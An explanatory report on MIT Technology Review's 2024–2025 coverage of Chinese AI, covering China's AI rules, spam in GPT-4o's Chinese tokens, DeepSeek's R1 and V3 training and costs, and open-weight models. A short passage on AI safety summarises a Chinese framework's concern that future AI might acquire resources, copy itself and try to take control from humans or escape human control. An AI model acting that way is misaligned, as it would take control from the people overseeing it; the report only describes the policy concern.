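# MIT Technology Review's reporting on Chinese AI, 2024 to 2025

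## Who covered Chinese AI for MIT Technology Review, and from what sources?

*MIT Technology Review*, an American technology magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, regularly covered Chinese artificial intelligence in 2024 and 2025. Two staff reporters wrote most of the coverage, Zeyi Yang in 2024 and Caiwei Chen from January 2025. Few American readers could have named a Chinese chatbot when Yang was writing, but within weeks of Chen's arrival, a chatbot from DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, was the top-rated app in Apple's US store.

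Their articles on AI repeatedly covered the Chinese government's AI rules, the models Chinese companies built and often gave away, and the American effort to keep the best computer chips out of China.

### Background and terms

Two events in the autumn of 2022 are the background to nearly all of this coverage. On October 7 the US government restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it has tightened these export controls several times since. On November 30 the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese companies then rushed to build their own chatbots, as The Star's *China's new rules on AI-generated content* (2023) recounted, while China banned ChatGPT. Chinese developers therefore did not face their best-known foreign competitor at home, but they had a shrinking choice of chips.

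ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and a program compares the prediction with the actual token. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of text. After training, the finished model generates answers for users one token at a time, a process called inference.

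Both stages need GPUs, the type of chip on which large AI models run. Nvidia, an American company, makes most of them. The computing used is often measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, so a thousand GPUs running nonstop for 30 days use 720,000 GPU-hours. The measure doesn't account for the type of GPU, which matters for China because an hour on a chip that Nvidia has slowed down to comply with US rules provides less computing than an hour on its best one.

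The magazine's coverage often mentions reasoning models and open-weight models. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers. It generates those steps as tokens, so it usually needs more computing at inference than an ordinary model does for the same question. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and adapt. The magazine often calls these models "open source," a loose use of the term because developers who release the weights commonly don't release the training data.

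The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the national internet regulator. Companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public have to register with it. But when someone abroad downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine, their questions never pass through the Chinese company's service.

### The two reporters

Yang had covered Chinese technology for several years before 2024. He studied at Peking University and took a master's degree in journalism and international affairs at Columbia. In June 2020 he became a reporting fellow at Rest of World, a news site about technology outside the West, and the tech site Protocol then hired him to cover China (Roush, 2021, *Protocol hires Yang to cover China technology*). His biography at MIT Technology Review gives his title as China reporter and says he covers technology in China and East Asia, including semiconductors,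 electric vehicles, social media and generative AI.

Yang also wrote China Report, the magazine's newsletter on technology in China. The sign-up form, MIT Technology Review's *When tech and control collide*, offered it "every Tuesday morning." In the newsletter, Yang could follow up a news story with more of his own interpretation, and some of the 2024 coverage is as much specialist commentary as news.

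Yang left MIT Technology Review in the summer of 2024, most likely between July 24 and August 15. A list of China readings from the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, includes two of his articles, dated July 23 and 24. *Wired hires four new editorial staffers* (Roush, 2024) reprints in full an August 15 memo in which Katie Drummond, the global editorial director of WIRED, told her staff that Yang was joining as a senior writer on China. The memo describes MIT Technology Review as his most recent employer but does not give his last day there.

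His successor, Chen, joined in January 2025. Roush (2025), in *MIT Tech Review hires Chen as a tech reporter*, announced her appointment on January 2 and said she would start the following week, so none of the magazine's 2024 staff coverage is hers.

Chen's path looks much like Yang's. According to Talking Biz News' *Rest of World hires Chen as China reporter*, she was born in Xiangyang, in central China, and studied at China Agricultural University in Beijing and the University of Colorado Denver before doing a master's in oral history at Columbia. It is safer to call her a former Rest of World reporter than to say she moved straight from there to the magazine, as some accounts of the handover do, because her Daily Dot author biography, *Caiwei Chen*, lists Rest of World as just one of several outlets that had run her work.

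Between Yang's departure and Chen's start, the magazine seems to have had no dedicated China reporter for nearly five months. During that gap, in late December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built its breakthrough. In her third week, Chen published an article on R1, DeepSeek's new reasoning model, and how the company had got this far under US export controls. The link directory CheeLinks lists the article under *how China's DeepSeek overcame US export sanctions* and dates it to Friday, January 24, 2025. The following Monday, DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's store and technology stocks fell, according to Scientific American's *Why DeepSeek's AI Model Just Became the Top-Rated App in the U.S.*

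### The main articles

The table lists the main articles on Chinese AI. It includes one by Will Douglas Heaven, who covers AI for the magazine, and one that Chen wrote as an exchange with John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*.

| Month | Author | Article | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Yang | *Four things to know about China's new AI rules in 2024* | The year ahead in regulation |
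| April 2024 | Yang | *Why the Chinese government is sparing AI from harsh regulations—for now* | Why regulators went easy on AI companies |
| May 2024 | Yang | *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* | Chinese text in an OpenAI model |
| June 2024 | Yang | *I tested out a buzzy new text-to-video AI model from China* | Kling, a video generator |
| July 2024 | Yang | *How to access Chinese LLM chatbots across the world* | A user's guide |
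| July 2024 | Yang | *Why Chinese companies are betting on open-source AI* | Open-weight models |
| January 2025 | Chen | *How a top Chinese AI model overcame US sanctions* | DeepSeek R1 and export controls |
| January 2025 | Heaven | *How DeepSeek ripped up the AI playbook* | DeepSeek's training methods |
| March 2025 | Chen | *Everyone in AI is talking about Manus. We put it to the test.* | Manus, an AI agent |
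| March 2025 | Chen | *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom. Now many stand unused.* | Idle computing capacity |
| June 2025 | Chen | *Manus has kick-started an AI agent boom in China* | Start-ups building agents |
| July 2025 | Chen | *Chinese universities want students to use more AI, not less* | AI in education |
| October 2025 | Chen | *DeepSeek may have found a new way to improve AI's ability to remember* | Storing text as images |
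| November 2025 | Chen and Thornhill | *The State of AI: Is China about to win the race?* | The US and China compared |
| November 2025 | Chen | *Quantum physicists have shrunk and "de-censored" DeepSeek R1* | An altered version of R1 |

MIT Technology Review Italia, the magazine's Italian edition, lists eleven articles by Chen between April 2025 and January 2026, and only four of them are about Chinese AI. Others cover used electric-car batteries, sodium-ion batteries, Google's Gemini 3, AI-generated junk video, and the wife of the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos. The Italian list is probably a selection, so the proportion is rough. Still, one person was covering a very large industry with only part of her time, so a gap in the archive doesn't mean that nothing happened in those months.

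### Where the reporting came from

Yang was based in New York, according to Drummond's memo, and Chen had worked there for Rest of World. Much of what they could learn about a company in Hangzhou or a data center in a Chinese province therefore came from the Chinese-language press, which both could read.

The most important outlets here are 36Kr and LatePost, which cover business and start-ups, and Jiazi Guangnian, which covers technology. Chen's data-center article took its estimate of idle computing capacity from Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. These outlets get interviews that foreign reporters do not. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave interviews to Chinese journalists well before he attracted interest abroad, and his remarks about chips reached English readers largely through translation. The magazine did its readers a service by reporting this material, but the figures it took from 36Kr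 are only as reliable as 36Kr's own reporting.

Other publications tended to credit the magazine with figures it had taken from other sources. UTS's *DeepSeek*, an article on the University of Technology Sydney website, cites *MIT Technology Review* for the claim that DeepSeek had stockpiled between 10,000 and 50,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Chen had reported two outside estimates, a lower one from 36Kr and a higher one from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The UTS article merged them into a single range and left out the original sources. It is therefore worth checking who produced any figure attributed to the magazine.

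For interpretation, Yang and Chen went mostly to academics and think-tank analysts, many of them at Western institutions. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, commented on export controls for the January 2025 article. Yang built his April 2024 article on regulation around the work of Angela Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong. Such experts know the policy record well and can explain what a rule is likely to mean, but for what happens inside companies they often rely on the same Chinese press reports as the reporter.

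The coverage also includes people with direct knowledge, though fewer of them. Chen interviewed Zihan Wang, a former DeepSeek employee who had gone on to a doctorate at Northwestern University, about working at the company. A former employee can describe firsthand how a lab treats its researchers, but may be fond of the place, and one person's experience is a small sample. For the data-center article, Chen spoke to contractors in the business, some of them anonymously. Their anonymity is understandable because the article is about wasted money, some of it spent by local governments. But readers can't judge what an anonymous speaker had to gain, so these accounts are most credible where they agree with the figures in the Chinese press.

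The reporters also tested some products themselves. Yang tried Kling in June 2024. In March 2025 Chen tried Manus, an AI agent, which is a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. She asked it to list notable reporters covering Chinese technology, find two-bedroom apartments in New York, and suggest candidates for the magazine's annual list of innovators under 35. These were sensible choices because she knew enough about at least two of the subjects to catch a bad answer. Three tasks and one tester can't establish how reliable a product is, but they give a fair idea of what using it was like that month, which a company's benchmark scores don't.

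The magazine almost never interviewed Chinese officials and rarely interviewed current company employees. DeepSeek did not answer its questions in January 2025, when interest in the company was at its height. Yang and Chen had to rely on published rules, and on scholars who read them closely, to learn what the government wanted. Their sources on DeepSeek's motives were Liang's interviews with Chinese media, one former employee, and the technical papers the company released with its models. The papers are by far the best of these sources on how the models work, but are of little use for learning how many chips the company owned or what officials had asked of it.

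## What did it report about China's AI rules, censorship and training data?

China already had binding AI rules when Yang published *Four things to know about China's new AI rules in 2024* in January 2024. Rules from 2022 cover recommendation algorithms, and others from 2023 cover deepfakes and similar synthetic media. The Interim Measures on generative AI, which matter most for chatbots, took effect on August 15, 2023. They require companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public to use lawful training data, screen the model's output and, in many cases, file the service with the CAC. Regulators had softened the measures before issuing them. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* pointed out that the final text applies only to services offered "to the public," so research and tools for a company's own staff are exempt.

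### Four things to expect

Yang covered four things: a national AI law, a "negative list" of restricted areas, outside evaluations of AI models, and lenient treatment of copyright. Van Rijmenam's *Navigating the AI Maze* summarized them.

China still has no AI law. Its cabinet, the State Council, announced in June 2023 that it planned to submit a draft to the legislature, and Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* expected no first draft before late 2024. But the five-year plan that the legislature issued in September 2023 left out an AI law, according to Bird & Bird's *TMT 2023 Annual Review and 2024 Outlook*. The legislature later included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' guide written in 2026, found no official draft.

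The promises have become more frequent. In July 2026, now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reported that a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said the agency would speed up work on the law. On November 3, Wang Ruomeng, another official at the agency, said much the same, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which noted that the country had no national AI statute. Three days later, the legislature's standing committee met to vote on new laws. The AI item in the headline of People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) was a treaty to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

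Some Chinese legal scholars defend the wait for a comprehensive AI law. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University favored rules for particular sectors first and a comprehensive law once conditions allow. They argued that industries using AI carry very different risks and that court cases and local pilot programs can show what a national law should contain. The argument is reasonable, but it also matches what the government was already doing.

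The negative list also came from scholars, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that wrote a model AI law in August 2023, translated in DigiChina's *Translation: Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023). Companies would need a government permit before developing or releasing anything on the list, as Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, explained in DigiChina's *Forum: Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*. Companies would benefit because they could build anything else without a permit. The drafters kept the idea in their second version and added a record-keeping system, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). But the model law has no legal force, and China has not adopted the list.

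The closest thing to it in force is a list of high-risk activities that need an ethics review by outside experts. The list is also relevant to Yang's forecast of outside evaluations. Since March 2026, organizations working on AI have had to set up internal ethics committees, and riskier projects may also have to go to outside experts. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces this design to general rules on research ethics from 2023. Under the August 2025 draft, as Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* summarized it, applicants would describe their algorithms, data sources, testing and plans for preventing harm, and reviewers would generally have 30 days to decide. The draft's high-risk activities include systems that strongly affect people's emotions or behavior and models able to mobilize public opinion.

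Yang's forecast came partly true two years later. But the outside experts mostly read an application, which is a weaker check than having an independent laboratory test the finished model for dangerous abilities.

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft by the legal scholars Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and colleagues, would let developers train on copyrighted material in most cases, but it isn't law. The courts have dealt mainly with what AI systems produce. The Legal 500 describes a ruling by the Beijing Internet Court that a user can own copyright in an AI-generated image if they made enough of the creative choices, while courts in Suzhou and Shanghai refused protection where the human contribution was too small. AI companies have also lost cases. In a dispute over Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, a Hangzhou court held that a platform can share liability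 for users' infringing images if it profits from them and takes no reasonable steps to prevent them.

None of this settles whether a company may train on copyrighted text without permission. "Lenient" was a fair description of the mood in January 2024, but there is still no law that guarantees developers lenient treatment. In July 2026 Zhi and Dai were still asking for clear rules on training data, and in September China Daily's *China's IP strategy adapts to AI era* (2026) reported that the government planned to refine its intellectual property rules for AI.

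### Angela Zhang's three phases

In April 2024 Yang interviewed the law professor Angela Zhang for *Why the Chinese government is sparing AI from harsh regulations—for now*. Zhang argued that Chinese regulation of a new industry tends to go through three phases. Regulators are lax at first and let companies grow, then crack down, often suddenly and on many fronts, and loosen again when the crackdown starts to hurt the economy. China's internet giants had just been through all three phases. They grew for years with little supervision until November 2020, when regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group, and a wide campaign against the sector followed. By 2022, with growth slowing, officials were promising to support the same companies.

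Zhang thought AI regulation was still in the lax phase and expected it to stay there for a while. Local governments share many interests with AI companies, so a city that has invested in a start-up, or hopes for jobs and tax revenue from it, has little reason to regulate it strictly. The national agencies also have different priorities. The CAC is mainly concerned with what people can read and say online, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is supposed to make industries grow. Zhang therefore thought the rules were strict only on speech and would otherwise stay light until a serious incident forced the government to act.

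Regulators have done a good deal since then. The table follows The Legal 500's account.

| Date | Rule or action | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Amendment to the Cybersecurity Law | Commits the state to supporting AI innovation and strengthening risk prevention, with no detailed duties for companies |
| September 2025 | Labelling measures | AI-generated content must carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, which platforms must check |
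| March 2026 | Ethics review measures | Internal committees, with outside experts for some high-risk work |
| April 2026 | CAC enforcement campaign | Targets unfiled services, poor control of training data, missing labels, and false or harmful content |
| July 2026 | Measures on human-like AI services | Providers must disclose that the companion is an AI, guard against emotional dependence and protect minors |

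The last of these is the hardest to fit to Zhang's prediction. The CAC and four other agencies issued the measures on April 10, 2026, and no single disaster seems to have prompted them. Roeingh, writing on a University of Cologne blog, describes a build-up of smaller cases in which some users spent heavily on their AI companions and younger ones spoke of relationships lasting months or years. Chinese regulators now treat emotional dependence, which has little to do with political speech, as a separate category of risk. They also issued the labelling rules without waiting for a catastrophe.

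Zhang was therefore too confident that a serious incident would have to come first. The prediction is also hard to test, because almost any harm that officials act on could be called serious.

Zhang's explanation has proved more accurate than her timing. Each of the new rules covers one kind of product or problem, and China still doesn't license powerful models. The Legal 500's guide describes nothing like the treatment of Ant Group, so the crackdown phase has yet to arrive. The guide also says that local governments both carry out national AI policy and supervise companies in their own areas, so the conflict of interest she described remains.

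The split between the agencies shows in which rules each one writes. The CAC led most of the AI-specific rules and ran the April campaign. CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), lists the industry ministry first among the eleven bodies behind the draft ethics rules.

### The spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Yang's best-known story about Chinese training data, *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites*, was about an American model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 with a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Within days, Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, extracted the 100 longest Chinese tokens and posted them online. Yang reported that only three were phrases people use in everyday conversation. The rest were related to gambling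 or pornography, and the longest advertised free Japanese pornographic videos.

The experts Yang consulted blamed poor data cleaning. Cai noted that the English tokens looked fine, and thought OpenAI might not have cleaned the Chinese text properly. Much of the spam probably came from websites that hijack unrelated pages to spread advertisements. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's questions.

All of that is sound, but Yang's newsletter the following week, *OpenAI's latest blunder shows the challenges facing Chinese AI models*, contains an error. More than 90 of the 100 longest tokens came from spam websites, and Yang inferred from this that 90% of the Chinese training text was spam. The first figure doesn't imply the second, because of how a tokenizer builds its vocabulary.

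Developers build the vocabulary by running a program over a large sample of text. The program starts with very small units, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side, and joins it into a new token, repeating this until the vocabulary is full. A common two-character word soon gets its own token, while a ten-character phrase gets one only if the same ten characters appear in the same order a great many times. Ordinary writers rarely repeat themselves so exactly, but spammers paste the same line onto thousands of pages.

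A hypothetical example shows how far apart the two figures can be. Suppose a sample of one billion Chinese characters includes 100 spam slogans, each ten characters long and copied 10,000 times. The slogans add up to ten million characters, or 1% of the text. If a string has to occur 5,000 times to become a token, and no ten-character string in the rest of the text occurs more than 1,000 times, the 100 longest tokens will all be spam.

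Later research supports this. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) examined the vocabularies of 23 language models. It classed a little over 23% of the GPT vocabulary's Chinese tokens longer than two characters as pornography or gambling, a much smaller share than among the 100 longest. In open collections of web text, the researchers judged 2–3% of the Chinese content to be polluted. They also estimated that pages connected with one spam token, the name of a Japanese adult-film actress, made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. They had no access to OpenAI's data, so they tested the method by adding spam to open datasets and checking whether the same tokens appeared. The 0.5% covers only one family of spam, so the total could be several times higher, but that would still be far below 90%.

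Yang's article also reported that users had found the spam tokens could make GPT-4o produce completely unrelated answers. A model that had seen these strings constantly in training should have handled them easily. These failures suggest that OpenAI built the vocabulary from dirtier text than it used to train the model.

A list of 100 tokens can't support broad conclusions about China's information resources, but some readers drew them from the episode. On Language Log, a linguistics blog at the University of Pennsylvania, the post *OpenAI's Chinese problem* introduced the newsletter by saying it would be difficult to avoid judging China's "knowledge basis and information resources overall."

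The newsletter's stronger point, which doesn't depend on the 90% figure, was that much of what Chinese people write goes into closed platforms such as WeChat, which outside companies can't freely copy. The open web, where AI developers collect most of their text, therefore has less good Chinese writing than the number of Chinese internet users would suggest, and spam makes up more of what is there. This also affects Chinese developers, unless they own a large platform. The China Project had raised the shortage of Chinese training data in 2023.

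One response has been to assemble collections of text for developers. In *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?*, David Cowhig, who translates Chinese policy documents, pointed to the fourth version of a "Chinese Internet Basic Corpus." He said it was meant to improve how AI handles Chinese and to keep training data ideologically pure. Developers who rely on such a collection may get cleaner text with less political variety.

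### Removing censorship from DeepSeek R1

Political control also affects what finished models say. A Chinese chatbot may avoid a question because the company's app filters the answer, or because the company trained the model to avoid it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets it without the app's filter, but the model still has the training that makes it avoid certain questions.

In *Quantum physicists have shrunk and "de-censored" DeepSeek R1* (November 2025), Chen reported on an attempt to undo that training. Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that applies mathematics from quantum physics to AI, had made a version of R1 that was 55% smaller. The company said the smaller model performed almost as well as the original and would answer political questions that the original avoided.

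Multiverse tested the original and altered models on about 25 questions it had written on subjects that Chinese models are known to restrict, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. OpenAI's GPT-5 rated how censored each answer was. The company said the altered model gave factual answers comparable to those of Western models.

That is decent evidence that the model had stopped dodging some famous questions, but it doesn't show much more. The company chose the questions and ran the test on its own product. Twenty-five questions can't cover all the subjects that Chinese censors care about, and a model can also mislead by leaving things out or by repeating the official view of a less famous event. Chen reported a similar doubt from Thomas Cao, who studies technology policy at Tufts University. He told her that censorship reaches into every layer of AI training in China, starting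 with data collection, and that a claim to have removed it completely may be an overstatement.

Many users abroad seem willing to accept the restrictions, judging by the title of ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*.

### How much the coverage said about AI safety

Dangers from advanced AI itself, such as a system that acts against its operators' wishes, get little coverage in these articles. One of Yang's four forecasts in January 2024 concerned outside safety evaluations, and the interview with Zhang raised the possibility of a serious incident. The main articles otherwise cover content control, products, chips and the contest with the United States. In a paper from the same month, Zhang (2024) warned more bluntly that China's leniency could lead to "AI-induced accidents and even disasters," and called for more international cooperation on safety.

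Chinese institutions were publishing on these dangers throughout the period. The model law of August 2023, from which the negative list came, already addressed the risks of increasingly advanced models. In April 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, released the first results of a safety benchmark for large models. The most important document was the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national committee for cybersecurity standards issued in September 2024. One risk it lists is that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from humans. A second version in September 2025 said more about how to keep AI from escaping human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). By 2026 the government was writing rules for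 AI agents under which decisions stay with the user.

The magazine had no dedicated China reporter when the first version appeared, which may be why that version got no article. Chen was in the job when the second version came out, but none of the main articles is about that one either. A reader who relied on the magazine could easily have concluded that Beijing worried about little besides what chatbots say.

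The framework's importance is open to dispute. It isn't legally binding, although The Legal 500 says it has influenced later rules and standards. Cowhig considers talk of an AI apocalypse a distraction, and sees Chinese leaders as more interested in how AI can help build a country guided by Xi Jinping's ideas. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. The Straits Times' version of the same story (2026) added that policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry American researchers. The CAC's enforcement campaign of April 2026 targeted missing labels, unfiled services and harmful content, which fits Yang and Chen's description of China much better than the framework's.

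## How did it explain DeepSeek, Qwen and the spread of open-weight models?

In July 2024, six months before DeepSeek's R1 made the practice famous, Yang explained why Chinese companies give their models away. The reasons he gave in his newsletter, *Why Chinese companies are betting on open-source AI*, were mostly commercial. Alibaba, the e-commerce group that develops the Qwen models, also rents out computing through its cloud business, and it hopes to supply the servers that developers need to run products built on Qwen. Start-ups benefit because they can adapt a working model and get a product to customers sooner than if they had trained their own.

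Yang's evidence included Qwen2's first place in a ranking on Hugging Face, the website where developers share open models, and an American start-up that had built on Qwen. One ranking and one start-up don't prove much, but he had noticed a real reversal. Many Chinese labs had started by building on Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

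His commercial explanation has held up fairly well. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks AI was probably a fringe issue for the central government until R1, and that companies chose on their own to release open models so they could catch up with American rivals and win users quickly. In *On China's open source AI trajectory*, he dates the government's embrace of open models to 2025, when Beijing approved an "AI+" plan that favors them. Stanford HAI gives state support a larger role, though not the only one. Both can be right if companies started releasing open models and the government backed the practice once it was working.

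### What DeepSeek R1 does

Chen's *How a top Chinese AI model overcame US sanctions* (January 2025) introduced R1 to the magazine's readers. R1 is a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek claimed it performed about as well. Hancheng Cao of Emory University told Chen that R1 could greatly help researchers with limited resources, especially in poorer countries. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft was most surprised by how simple the engineering was.

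DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), supports what Papailiopoulos said. The company gave the base version of V3 mathematics and coding problems and collected 16 attempts at each one. A program rewarded attempts for a correct final answer and for using the required format, but did not score the reasoning. Training then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's "advantage," which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so a rare success leads to a large adjustment. The more common method trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt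 should have gone, and DeepSeek saved computing power by not using one.

With this training alone, an early version called R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American high school mathematics competition. Papailiopoulos had also told Chen that DeepSeek prioritized accurate answers over detailing every logical step. That describes the reward well, but it could mislead readers into thinking that R1 skips steps, when R1-Zero's written working grew longer as training went on. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, so DeepSeek added worked examples and more training to produce the readable R1.

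The claim that R1 matched o1 was true for some subjects. These percentages are from DeepSeek's paper. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to use from mainland China.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition coding) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot (practical coding) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
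| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 was as good as o1 on tasks where a program can easily check the answer, which are also the tasks DeepSeek could train it on most. It answered far fewer factual questions correctly than o1 did.

Chen also reported that DeepSeek had released six smaller versions of R1 that could run on a laptop. DeepSeek made them by training existing models, four from the Qwen family and two from Llama, on about 800,000 examples it had put together while building R1. The release therefore depended on the open-weight sharing that Yang had described. The smallest model has 1.5 billion parameters and runs on almost any computer. The largest has 70 billion, which take up about 140 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, too much for most laptops.

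DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded in 2015. High-Flyer used AI to trade, and by 2019 it was China's top-ranked hedge fund, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Such trading firms often run their own data centers, so DeepSeek began with experienced engineers and a supply of chips. Chen's account of this origin usefully corrected the idea that DeepSeek was a tiny start-up with no established backing.

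### What V3 cost

The number most people remember about DeepSeek, a training cost of about $5.6 million, comes from the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It covers V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the GPU-hours used by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
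| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training, to make it a useful assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Chen later put V3's training at 2.6 million GPU-hours. That figure covers only the pre-training stage and is truncated to one decimal place. The other two stages make up less than 5% of the total, so her point about efficiency still holds.

The dollar figure is easier to misuse. In January 2025, many people wrongly compared it with an American company's whole research budget. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and the trial runs in which it tested designs and data. The figure is also based on a rental price for the 2,048 GPUs, not what the company paid to buy and house them, and it includes no salaries. A later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* reported that turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, bringing the total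 for both to about $5.9 million.

DeepSeek's figure of 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training V3 is believable. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, so pre-training needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That works out to about 340 trillion operations a second for each GPU, well within what the chip can do. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used different formulas and arrived at a similar figure, about 2.5 million GPU-hours.

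Much of the saving came from a design called "mixture of experts," in which the model consists of many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta needed 30.84 million GPU-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, 11 times as many as V3 required. The Llama model uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, also 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. So the design alone accounts for nearly the whole difference.

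V3 was an impressive piece of engineering, but DeepSeek had published the method, so others could copy it and DeepSeek's cost advantage was never likely to last. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which has the same kind of design, took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

### Start-ups, agents and universities

In February 2025 Chen followed the R1 story with an article on four other Chinese start-ups. Stepfun built large general-purpose models, and ModelBest made small ones for phones and other devices. Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Infinigence AI worked on combining different brands of chip to train models. The article was sensible after a month in which foreign readers had heard about only one Chinese company.

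Of Chen's four, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has done the most to justify its place. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) lists its GLM 5.3 among the open models that can do much of the coding work that companies pay Anthropic for. But the four did not include Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up that later released the most talked-about Chinese model of 2026.

Chen's March 2025 test of Manus, which she compared to a capable intern who sometimes cuts corners, was also partly about open weights. Manus ran on several models, including Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Qwen, so its developers had built a well-known product without training a large model of their own. The Wire China reported that one of the founders credited "the amazing open-source community" in the launch video and promised to release some of the company's own work. By June, when Chen wrote about the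 wave of Chinese agent start-ups that followed, building on other companies' models had become a normal way to start an AI company.

The July 2025 article on universities reported that teachers had told students two years earlier to keep AI out of their assignments, but universities were now offering AI courses and encouraging students to use it well. Chen made this change part of a larger argument later that year.

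### Does wide use matter more than having the best model?

In November 2025 Chen and John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* debated whether China was about to win the AI race. Chen drew on Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread. Ding argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, gives the most power to the country that uses it across its whole economy, even if another country invented it. If AI works the same way, Chen argued, wide use may matter more than having the best model in a given month. China's cheap open-weight models and its enthusiasm for applying them would then matter a great deal.

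Ding's own research, however, has tended to find China better at producing headline breakthroughs than at spreading technology through ordinary businesses. After R1, he told Fortune (2025) that he had been wrong about China's ability to make cutting-edge breakthroughs, but the concession did not extend to his doubts about diffusion.

According to King's College London, the United States has about 12 times as much private investment in AI as China and also leads in foundation models and chip design. In another analysis, cited in *The Race for Global Domination in AI*, Ding found that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had together invested over eight times as much in data centers and similar infrastructure as China's seven leading internet companies. Every answer an AI model gives takes computing power, so this gap hurts a country that prioritizes diffusion as well as one that prioritizes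 the frontier.

Chen's argument depends on how much useful work a model can do when it is a few months behind the best. If it can do most useful work, customers will choose on price and convenience, and open weights will spread. If businesses keep paying extra for the best model, most of the revenue will go to the companies at the frontier. In late 2025 there was little evidence either way. R1 had been a sensation, but Cloutier and colleagues say that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work," which is surely an exaggeration, though not a ridiculous one.

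### How the argument looks after 2026

Chen continued to make this argument in 2026. *What's next for AI in 2026*, which she wrote with colleagues in January, predicted that more Silicon Valley products would run on Chinese models, and in February she wrote *What's next for Chinese open-source AI*. Adoption figures since then mostly support her view.

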